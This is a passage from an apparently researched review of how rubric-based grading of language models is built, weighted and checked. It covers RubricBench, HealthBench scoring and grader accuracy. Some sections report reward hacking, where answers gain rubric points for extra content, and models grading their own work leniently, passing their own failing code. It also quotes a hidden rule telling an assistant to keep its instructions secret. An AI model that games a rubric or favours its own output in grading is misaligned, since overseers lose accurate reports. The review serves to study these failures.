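That choice carries a risk in both methods. If the strong model confidently repeats a false claim that the weak model never mentions, a criterion against the claim would favour the weak model, so the filter would remove the one criterion that could expose the error. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or admitted uncertainty, and advise switching it off in those areas.

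### Keeping the criteria that graders agree on

Some criteria are too vague for graders to apply consistently. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) detects them by having at least three graders apply every criterion to the same answers. An earlier method kept a criterion only if all the graders agreed on every answer. Occasional errors add up, so this rule is very strict. With three graders and ten answers, an error rate of only about 4.5% per grader would eliminate three-quarters of the criteria.

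CalibratedRubric instead estimates how reliably graders can apply each criterion:

(1 + answers on which all graders agree) / (2 + all answers graded)

In the strictest setting, the filter keeps only criteria that score at least 0.8. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine out of ten answers scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept, while one with unanimous verdicts on eight scores 0.75 and is removed. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement between model graders and human marks from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

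The filter uses no human marks, so the improvement is evidence that it removes criteria which model graders apply badly. But the comparison is between an easier set of criteria and the full set, and it doesn't show that the shorter rubric ranks answers better. Graders may disagree on a criterion because it covers something difficult and important. On the legal tasks, the estimated reliability of a criterion also correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well graders matched people on it.

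This stage uses no outside information, and the method cannot add a criterion that the drafts lack. It also keeps criteria on which the graders all make the same mistake. In the ibuprofen case, every grader would agree on whether an answer "mentions stomach irritation", so the method would keep that criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) uses the same signal to rewrite disputed criteria instead of dropping them, which raises different problems about agreement. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) combines the signal with a measure of how much the resulting parts overlap to choose between ways of splitting a criterion.

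Other filters remove criteria based on which answers meet them. *Prosa* (2026), a Portuguese-language benchmark, tested 16 models on 1,000 questions and removed criteria that all 16 met or all 16 failed. It also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one met, and criteria whose verdicts changed between identical runs. Removing a criterion that every model fails leaves the ranking unchanged, but it raises all the scores and can hide a shared weakness.

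Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, graded three leading models on five difficult clinical cases against 184 criteria written by clinicians. The clinicians had rated 108 of the criteria critical, and none of the models met 55 of these. A filter like Prosa's, applied to those three models, would have deleted all 55 criteria and hidden the failures they exposed.

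### Setting the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice and require no judgment about importance, but they can make a minor point count as much as the main one, as in Sabiá-4's criteria for the ATP question.

Experts can set the weights instead. In the clinical study, they rated each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed the ratings. The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. Even so, weighting hardly changed the total scores, because more than half the criteria had the top weight and only ten had the lowest. Pooled over the five cases, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43% of the weighted points and met 45% of the criteria. The other two models' scores also moved by about 2 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

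Weights matter more when scores are close. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a test of a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria under three headings. Giving each heading equal weight swapped the order of two models, Solar and Llama 3.1, but all four models still outscored the students.

A model that sets weights usually does so by picking labels to which researchers have already assigned numbers. Rubricon's labels are worth 5, 3 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They also tried giving the grader the criteria and labels and asking for one overall mark. This worked better in training than a sum with fixed weights, but the mark is harder to explain.

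*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) presents a more careful way to get weights from a model. The model compares the criteria two at a time, picks the more important one in each pair, and revises comparisons that contradict each other. This improved accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The number of comparisons grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 criteria. The paper warns that in fields such as healthcare the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance, and suggests using experts' comparisons there. A model with no information about ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys would have no reason to rank a kidney warning highly, even if someone else had put it in the rubric.

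Weights can also be set statistically, as Shen and colleagues do by reducing the weight of criteria that tend to pass and fail together. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, with equal variances, their formula gives the overlapping pair about 0.75 each and the third 1. The pair then counts for about one and a half criteria instead of two. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with model-set weights and 73.3% with the correlation-based weights. The differences are small for 350 pairs, but the three methods ranked in the same order with a second grader and on a much larger set of human preferences.

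CalibratedRubric gives more weight to criteria that help distinguish the tested systems. Under its statistical model, a criterion is most informative when half the answers meet it. One that 95% meet would get only about a fifth as much weight, if it separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. This is efficient for ranking. In one set of financial tasks, 49 selected criteria reproduced the ranking as well as 131 random ones. But the weights reflect how informative a criterion is, not how important it is, so a warning that nearly every answer includes would get little weight even though it may be the most serious omission when it is missing.

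### HealthBench's design and scoring rule

In HealthBench, physicians set the weights of the criteria, which can be negative. Ismail and colleagues note that these physicians had practised in 60 countries. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion assesses accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. One subset covers 34 criteria that several physicians validated, and another contains 1,000 especially hard conversations.

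Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their points, and divides by the total of the positive points:

score = points for all criteria met / total of all positive points

A result below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 would become 1. Negative points reduce the numerator but are not counted in the denominator, so an answer gets full marks by meeting every positive criterion and no negative one.

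One of their examples concerns a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer gets 10 points for telling the user in its first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. An answer that mentions fluids but gives no dose scores 17/25, or 0.68, if it tells the user to call for help at the start, and 7/25, or 0.28, if it does so only later. If it never does, the total is −3 and the score is 0. Because two criteria cover the call for help, leaving it out lowers the score sharply, which seems right in an emergency. The same pairing could distort a score if a model produced it by accident, as RubricRAG sometimes did.

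Descriptions of the rule differ on when to replace negative scores with 0. Ravichandran and colleagues do it for each answer. Shen and colleagues do it only after averaging the answers' scores, which they describe as the benchmark's recommended presentation. The first method can give a higher score to a model that occasionally gives dangerous advice. For example, two answers scoring 0.6 and −0.4 average 0.3 under the first method and 0.1 under the second.

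### When an omitted criterion changes the winner

Suppose that a rubric for a medical question has four criteria, and two answers meet them as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | +8 | met | met |
| States the dose limit | +5 | met | not met |
| Asks about allergies | +3 | not met | met |
| Invents a source | −6 | met | not met |
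| **Score** | | **7/16 = 0.44** | **11/16 = 0.69** |

Answer B wins clearly. If the rubric writer had not thought of invented sources, A would score 13/16, or 0.81, and beat B, which would still score 0.69. Every remaining verdict would be correct, so a panel of graders could agree perfectly on the shorter rubric and still put the answer with the invented source first.

In this example, including the criterion matters more than its exact weight. A leads by 2 points without it, so any penalty above 2 puts B ahead. Even if every criterion counted for one point, B would win 2/3 to 1/3. A better weighting method cannot make up for a missing criterion.

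Some rubric writers avoid negative points by rewarding the absence of the fault. With "Cites only real sources" at +6, A would score 13/22 (0.59) and B 17/22 (0.77). B would still lead by 4 points, but a blank answer would score 6/22 (0.27) instead of 0, because it invents no sources.

Rubrics often contain few criteria that check for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that criteria rewarding the presence of some content held 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined, while those requiring that a claim be true or that something be absent held 8.6%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) suggests this is because a writer can list what an answer should contain but not all the ways it could go wrong. A longer answer can then gain points for extra content and lose few for its mistakes.

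That paper proposes that the grader raise the weight of each criterion that penalizes a fault until the penalty is at least as large as the credit the answer could gain from the content the fault affects. For instance, if the invented source in answer A supports the dose limit, the penalty should be at least 5. This strengthens the few such criteria a rubric already has, but someone still has to think of a fault before the rubric can penalize it.

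## How model-written criteria compare with experts' criteria

One way to judge a model-written rubric is to compare it with an expert's rubric for the same question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this by having model graders use their own criteria and then criteria written by people.

### Changing only the rubric

RubricBench contains 1,147 questions, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The researchers took them from existing collections of human preferences and kept only hard cases. A pair could qualify because the question made several demands at once, because model graders reasoned badly about it, or because the worse answer looked better, for instance by being at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone.

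Nine annotators, all practitioners or doctoral candidates in computer science and related fields, wrote the human rubrics. For each question, two annotators independently drafted criteria without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only criteria that had consensus. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each model chose between the two answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question, and with the human rubric. Guessing would score 50%.

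| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own. For every model except DeepSeek V3.2, using a rubric it wrote itself raised accuracy by less than 7 points over using no rubric.

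More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Repeated revision changed Gemini 3 Flash's score by less than a point, but the same model reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

A small experiment with people suggests that the problem was mostly the rubrics rather than how the models applied them. Two people marked 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric. They picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's. Gemini's accuracy on those pairs fell from 83% with the human rubrics to 54% with its own.

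### What the models' rubrics missed

One user in the benchmark asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One answer was only a request for the rate, while the other gave a figure based on an assumed rate of 3%.

Under the human rubric, a good answer should point out that key information is missing, avoid calculating from guessed figures, and ask the user for what it needs. The model's rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right under whatever assumptions the answer had made. People preferred the answer that asked for the rate, but it failed the model's rubric because it lacked a number, while the answer that assumed a rate of 3% passed. A more careful grader would not have helped, because the answer that assumed 3% met the model's criteria.

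The missing rate matters because a single deposit of 120,000, compounded yearly for 30 years, grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 689,000 at 6%. If the user meant 120,000 a year, the deposits alone come to 3.6 million. The human rubric is also debatable. An answer that asked for the rate and showed the results at 3% and 6% would break its rule against guessed figures, though many users would probably find that answer the most helpful.

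Another user wanted Java code to convert any SQL database query into a MongoDB query, "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric took the demand at face value and also required things the user had never mentioned, such as particular software libraries.

In both examples, the model wrote criteria for carrying out the request, while the people asked whether the request could be carried out as written. The scores by subject fit this pattern. With Gemini 3 Flash, the human rubrics added only 11 points on instruction-following questions, where the requirements are mostly explicit. They added 19 on science and mathematics, 28 on general chat, 29 on coding and 66 on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal.

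The safety figure partly reflects how the researchers set the task. To generate Gemini's rubrics, they prompted it for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives", without mentioning safety. The human annotators' guidelines listed safety as one of five headings. A prompt that mentioned safety might have removed much of that difference. But safety questions make up only 7% of the benchmark, so they account for less than 5 points of Gemini 3 Flash's overall gap of 27.

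Zhang and colleagues also tested five methods of drafting rubrics with models and found that the rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. CheckEval recovered the most, but it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen, so its score partly reflects human input.

### Hard pairs and later results

How the pairs were selected probably makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. One filter kept pairs because model graders' reasoning about them was poor, which puts rubrics written by similar models at a disadvantage that human-written rubrics don't share.

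Even on easier pairs, though, a model can do worse with its own rubrics than with none. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks of human preference, where it averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. Those benchmarks have no human rubrics, so the size of the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics there is unknown.

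Newer models have not done much better on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics, slightly below the 61.1% it scored without any.

Rubricon, the pipeline that repeatedly adds and removes criteria, reached 59.8% accuracy using GPT-5.1. This can't be compared with the figures in the table, because Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10. Just over half qualified (1,760 of 3,441). If the rest were decided at random, overall accuracy would be about 55%, about the same as GPT-5.1's accuracy with a rubric written in one go. The best rival method scored 59.3%, and the difference between that and Rubricon's score is well within the margin of error.

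One method has nearly matched the human rubrics. Sun and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of human choices between two answers. They gave a model each pair along with the human choice, and it proposed criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the other, which produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. The system then learned which criteria suit which questions and how much weight to give each, and it applied six to each new question. With this bank, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using its own rubrics and 83.1% using the human ones.

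This impressive result suggests that tens of thousands of human choices can stand in for human-written criteria, but RubricBench was built partly from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect the habits of the people who made the choices. The system also scored 82.4% on science and mathematics questions while hardly ever selecting a criterion specific to those subjects. Using a single criterion per question was enough for 81.5% accuracy, whereas giving all six equal weight cut accuracy to 64.3%. The system may therefore have learned what those annotators tend to prefer more than what makes a scientific answer correct.

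### Newer models on medical questions

HealthBench allows a different comparison because physicians wrote its criteria. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three recent models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B) write rubrics for 105 of its questions. They measured whether improving an answer by one rubric, either the model's or the physicians', also improved it by the other.

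The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Terra answers the question, and a grader marks the answer against both rubrics.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra edits its answer, changing as little as possible, so that it meets every criterion in the model-written rubric.
3. The grader marks the edited answer against the physicians' rubric.
4. The researchers count how many of the physicians' criteria that the answer had failed it now meets, subtracting any that it has newly failed.

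If an answer failed ten of the physicians' criteria, and the edited version met two of those but failed one that the original had met, the score would be 10%. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, editing answers to fail every criterion, and repeated both versions with the two rubrics swapped.

When answers were revised to meet all of Claude Opus 5's criteria, they also met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. For the other two rubric writers, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was much larger when answers were revised to fail every model-written criterion. They then failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met.

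The likely reason is that a strong model's answer already meets most of the criteria the two rubrics share. Most of the model-written criteria it still misses don't matter to the physicians. When the researchers edited answers to meet one missing criterion at a time, meeting 82–87% of the model-written criteria did not change the physicians' marks. Developers can therefore use a model-written rubric to detect when a good model has become worse, but it is a poor guide to improving the model.

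Tkachenko and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on Rubricon's rubrics for HealthBench. Its score on new questions rose by 20.5% under the physicians' criteria, perhaps because a weaker model has more left to learn from what the model-written and physicians' criteria have in common. Rubricon also had access to physicians' example answers when it wrote those rubrics, so the improvement doesn't come from model-written criteria alone.

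Comparisons of rankings outside medicine show similar results. *GenRubric* (2026) covers 700 questions with expert rubrics, each answered by eight models. The rankings from GPT-5.2's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' rankings, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6's rubrics had 0.41. The answer that GPT-5.2's rubrics ranked first was among the experts' top answers only 22% of the time.

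### Where model-drafted criteria do better

Models seem much better at naming broad qualities than at writing criteria for a particular question. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to write one set of criteria for each of four tasks: open conversation, replies to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. They call their framework GER-Eval.

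The models typically wrote five to eight criteria per task, such as coherence, relevance and engagement. Most of these corresponded to criteria that people had written for the same task. When the models saw only a description of the task, the share that did so ranged from 67% for Qwen2.5 to 92% for Mixtral. These figures are far higher than RubricBench's, but the test is easier because a model and a person will both list "coherence" for almost any summary. To notice that a savings question has no interest rate, they would have to think about that particular question.

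Naming a quality is also easier than applying it consistently. Siro and colleagues had several models mark the same texts using criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama. On conversations, the models agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On the biomedical summaries, every correlation was below 0.2. GPT-4o's criterion for the use of terminology sounds sensible, but its correlation was 0.00, so it did not work as a shared standard there.

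When the models applied human-written criteria, their marks correlated with human marks at 0.77 to 0.82 in conversation, but at only −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. So at least part of their weakness on factual material comes from the grading rather than the criteria. The models in this study are fairly old, and newer ones may know more biomedicine.

In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had the rubric writer draw on survey articles, which review the research on a topic. GPT-4.1 mini extracted about 21,000 questions and 160,000 criteria from surveys in 75 fields. The researchers compared rubrics based on the survey, rubrics written from the question alone, and hybrids that combined the two and kept up to eight of the most important criteria. About 61% of the hybrid criteria came from the surveys.

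Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, rated the criteria in their own fields. In each of the three kinds of rubric, they thought 84–86% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer. The question-only rubrics had the highest share of faulty criteria, at 11%, partly because some criteria checked for a citation to a paper that does not exist. Using a survey article to write the rubric helps to prevent that kind of mistake.

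The annotators also compared pairs of answers and agreed with one another 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, choosing without a rubric, agreed with them about 71% of the time. When the researchers combined the model's verdicts with the marks it gave each answer on the hybrid criteria, its agreement with the annotators rose to about 74%. This narrowed the gap between its agreement with the annotators and their agreement with one another from 12.7 points to 9.6. The gain is modest, and the final choice still depended partly on the model's direct verdict.

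The annotators rated only the criteria already in the rubrics, so their ratings can't show what the rubrics left out. The RubricBench and ResearchQA results are therefore compatible. Most of the criteria a model proposes can be worth including even if the model omits much of what an expert would ask for.

### Are experts' criteria the right standard?

All the comparisons with human rubrics assume that the human criteria are a good standard. This assumption is weakest where researchers count matching criteria. RubricBench calls a generated criterion "hallucinated" if it matches nothing in the human rubric, and by that measure 54% to 76% of the models' criteria were hallucinated. That figure includes any sensible criteria that the annotators didn't think of, and any that the senior reviewer removed because only one annotator had proposed them.

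The matching rule is also strict, because a generated criterion must accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one. Suppose an expert's rubric requires a warning that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys. A generated criterion requiring "the main risks of combining these drugs" would be too broad to match. One requiring a question about how long the patient plans to take ibuprofen would match no expert criterion, though a pharmacist might welcome it.

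In a second measure from the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. A model may rate criteria that resemble its own too highly, but 17.9% is far below the 54–76% counted as "hallucinated", which suggests that most of those criteria were extra or differently worded rather than absurd. The choice of measure also mattered on HealthBench, where Skalnes and colleagues found that overlap with the physicians' criteria fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 under a stricter definition of a match.

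A fairer comparison would include how many of one expert's criteria a second expert recovers. If two experts working separately share only 60% of their criteria, a model that recovers 50% is close to human performance. Researchers could calculate this overlap from the two independent drafts behind each RubricBench rubric.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on matching criteria. The annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the two answers, yet those rubrics usually picked out the answer that other people had preferred, which an arbitrary list could not have done. But the results show only that human criteria predict human preferences, which can be mistaken or matters of taste.

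Sun and colleagues' bank and the human rubrics were almost equally accurate on RubricBench, but they disagreed on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those. In one case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favoured a long reply full of topics the user hadn't asked for, while people had preferred the short one. Of the 42 pairs that both methods got wrong, the researchers attributed 18 to taste and 5 to probable errors in the recorded preferences.

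Specialists' rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry questions from one professional benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. On HealthBench, Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with deliberately bad answers, which a model had written to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. When the physicians' own criteria were weighted equally, the physicians' answers scored higher only about 60% of the time. Either the criteria miss much of what makes an answer good, or the physicians' answers were often poor and the deliberately bad ones not bad enough. Either way, agreement with an expert rubric is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem.

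These doubts matter more for some criteria than for others. A pharmacist can check whether a kidney warning belongs in the ibuprofen rubric, whether a person or a model proposed it, but no expert can check in the same way whether an assistant should ask for a missing interest rate or assume one and say so. The human rubric there reflects its writers' choice about how assistants should behave, and a model's criteria may score badly against it only because they reflect a different choice.

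## Grading each criterion, and favouring one's own answers

Even with a sound rubric, scores will be wrong if the grader misjudges which criteria an answer meets. Once the rubric is settled, a developer must choose how to present the criteria and which model grades the answers.

### One prompt or many

A grader can mark an answer against the whole rubric in one call, or take one criterion per call. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study that the research organisation RAND published in April, compared five procedures:

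- Single rubric: one prompt contains the task, the answer and the experts' marking guide, and the grader returns one mark.
- List of items: the grader checks each item in a separate call, and the passes are added up.
- Decomposition: a model splits the guide into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the guide in more detail before grading starts.
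- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy tries variants of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice answers.

The researchers tested these on school essays, replies to harmful requests, long biology answers and logs of AI agents ordering DNA, all of which experts had marked. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' marks, as a share of the scale. An error of 0.038 on the DNA logs is about a quarter of a point on their 0-to-6 scale.

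| Procedure | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across five models and four tasks, the single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of 20 combinations, though often by a tiny margin. RAND's headline figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these models with weaker graders that also used the single-rubric prompt, so it shows the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler procedure.

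The elaborate procedures may have failed because of how the researchers set them up. DSPy optimised its prompts using practice answers that a model had generated for the purpose, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted the prompts to the quirks of those answers. On the DNA logs, four of the five models had the same error after optimisation (0.188), which suggests that the new prompts led them to give much the same marks whatever the log contained. Decomposition also used practice answers to set its weights, and it changed the rubric, so its poor results don't show that marking one criterion at a time is a bad idea.

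The list of items is a better test of that, and its results were mixed. It helped the three smaller models grade the biology answers, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. It made all five models worse at grading the DNA logs. Small models may lose track when they have to apply many criteria at once. All five models are now old, and none reasoned at length before replying.

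Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, checked individual verdicts instead of total marks, and found that graders were more accurate when given one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist. Asking for an explanation before the verdict also helped. These findings are compatible with RAND's, because errors can cancel in a total. A grader that wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another of equal weight still gets the total right. Grading each criterion in a separate call therefore seems most worthwhile when someone will use the individual verdicts, for instance to find out what an answer lacks.

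Checking each criterion separately can also be expensive. A record of a coding agent's work may run to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), so checking 20 criteria this way means reading a million tokens, unless the system can reuse its earlier processing.

### How often graders misjudge a criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how accurately graders apply single criteria to long pieces of work. It has 2,458 items, 1,615 from research reports and 843 from records of coding agents. Each item pairs a model's work with one criterion and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

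The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the grader passes criteria that the work meets and how often it fails criteria that the work doesn't meet. A grader that passed everything would score 50%. Among 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. The best models therefore do about as well as a trained person. At these rates, either would misjudge roughly one of 20 criteria per research report and two of 20 per coding record.

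Graders make more errors on some kinds of criteria than on others. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on criteria about the format of research reports but 86.4% on criteria about their logic. On coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% overall but 72.1% on criteria about tool use. Those criteria may require checking every relevant action in a long record. The coding records averaged 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the reports.

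In one example, which the researchers condensed from a real case, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or mention that rule. A user asks it to paste a secret key, and it refuses, citing the rule. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The grader passed the response because it protected the key, in effect judging whether the assistant behaved safely. The correct verdict is a fail, because the response disclosed the rule.

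RuVerBench probably overstates graders' accuracy slightly, because Peng and colleagues removed the criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 6% of the total. Graders do much worse on RUBRICEVAL, which was built from criteria on which graders had disagreed. On its hard set, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.0%, barely above chance, and GPT-5.1's was 72.3%.

However, the verdicts treated as correct for that hard set came from models. Pan and colleagues kept an item when OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on it, then used their shared verdict as the answer. The highest-scoring grader was o3, with 84.8%, so its lead is partly circular. People who labelled a sample of 160 items from the easy and hard sets agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 85% of the time, so some of the other graders' apparent mistakes must be errors in the answer key.

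### Measuring self-preference

If a grader makes mistakes at the same rate whoever wrote the answer, comparisons between answerers can still be right despite a fair number of mistakes. Self-preference distorts comparisons more because its mistakes favour one answerer. It is also hard to measure, because a model that gives its own answers high marks may be biased or may simply write good answers.

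Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with this by looking only at criteria that an answer has failed. A pass on any of them is a mistake, however good the rest of the answer may be. They count how often a grader makes that mistake with its own answers and compare it with the rate for unrelated models, leaving out the grader's own family:

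self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that it wrongly passes / average share for unrelated models

Suppose a grader's own answers failed 40 criteria and it wrongly passed 12 of them, or 30%. For three unrelated models, it wrongly passed 8%, 10% and 12% of failed criteria, an average of 10%. The ratio of its own rate to that average is 3. Another grader might wrongly pass 60% of its own failures and 60% of other models' failures. That grader is far too lenient, but its ratio is 1 because the two rates are equal.

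The researchers had 12 models answer questions from three benchmarks and then grade all the answers, one criterion at a time. On two of the benchmarks, a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion, so the correct verdicts don't depend on any model's opinion.

The first, IFEval, tests simple instructions such as "use no commas". Most ratios were close to 1, and only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly above it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its own answers failed only 32 criteria, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 2.5.

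These low ratios offer limited reassurance, because a grader that passes most failures from any model will also have a low ratio. Gemma 3 27B wrongly passed 95% of its own failures and 88% of those by unrelated models. Dividing the first rate by the second gives its ratio, which could not have exceeded 1.14 even if it had passed all its own failures. It still gave the right verdict 89% of the time, because most answers had followed most instructions.

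### How GPT-5 could be 97% accurate and have a ratio of 20

The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, asks models to write programs. Each criterion was a test that the program should pass, and the grader had to predict whether it would pass by reading the code. The table shows the results for five of the graders.

| Grader | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Overall accuracy |
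|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 | 74% |

GPT-5's two figures are compatible because its own programs rarely failed. They failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of those failures as passes. These mistakes would lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points across all of its about 68,000 verdicts, and by 2.3 points across the verdicts on its own programs.

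The 128 wrong passes would also raise GPT-5's score only modestly, from 94.1% to 96.3%, assuming no mistakes in the other direction. But they would hide more than a third of its failures. If a developer used these verdicts in training, they would reward the model for many of the errors it most needed to correct.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high mainly because GPT-5 was excellent at finding other models' bugs. Claude Haiku wrongly passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.7 because it also missed many of other models' failures. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how badly a grader judges its own work. Anyone reporting it should also give the percentage of failures the grader wrongly passed, both for its own work and for other models'.

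Part of the gap also comes from difficulty. A strong programmer's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle, and about 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the 12 graders found hard to judge. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's verdicts on tests that both it and another strong model failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the ratios are imprecise, but both are well above 1.

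What remains may be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism in the ordinary sense. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand it again when grading that program. Likewise, a model that doesn't know about the kidneys can't notice that the ibuprofen answer leaves them out. The ratio counts this repeated mistake as self-preference. Comparing tests that two models both failed doesn't rule it out, because the models may have failed for different reasons, and GPT-5 may notice only the other model's mistake.

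Nine of the models also had to guess whether they had written each program. Their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. That fits a preference for familiar work, but a model might also recognise a program because it would have solved the problem the same way, with the same mistakes.

Both explanations support not letting a model mark its own answers, but they call for different remedies. Hiding stylistic clues might reduce favouritism, though it would not correct a misunderstanding.

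### When there is no program to check the verdicts

HealthBench has physicians' criteria but no official record of which answers meet them, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models from different families. By that standard, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54. Six of the 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1, and four had ratios clearly below it. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 0.71, which means it was stricter about its own failures than about other models'.

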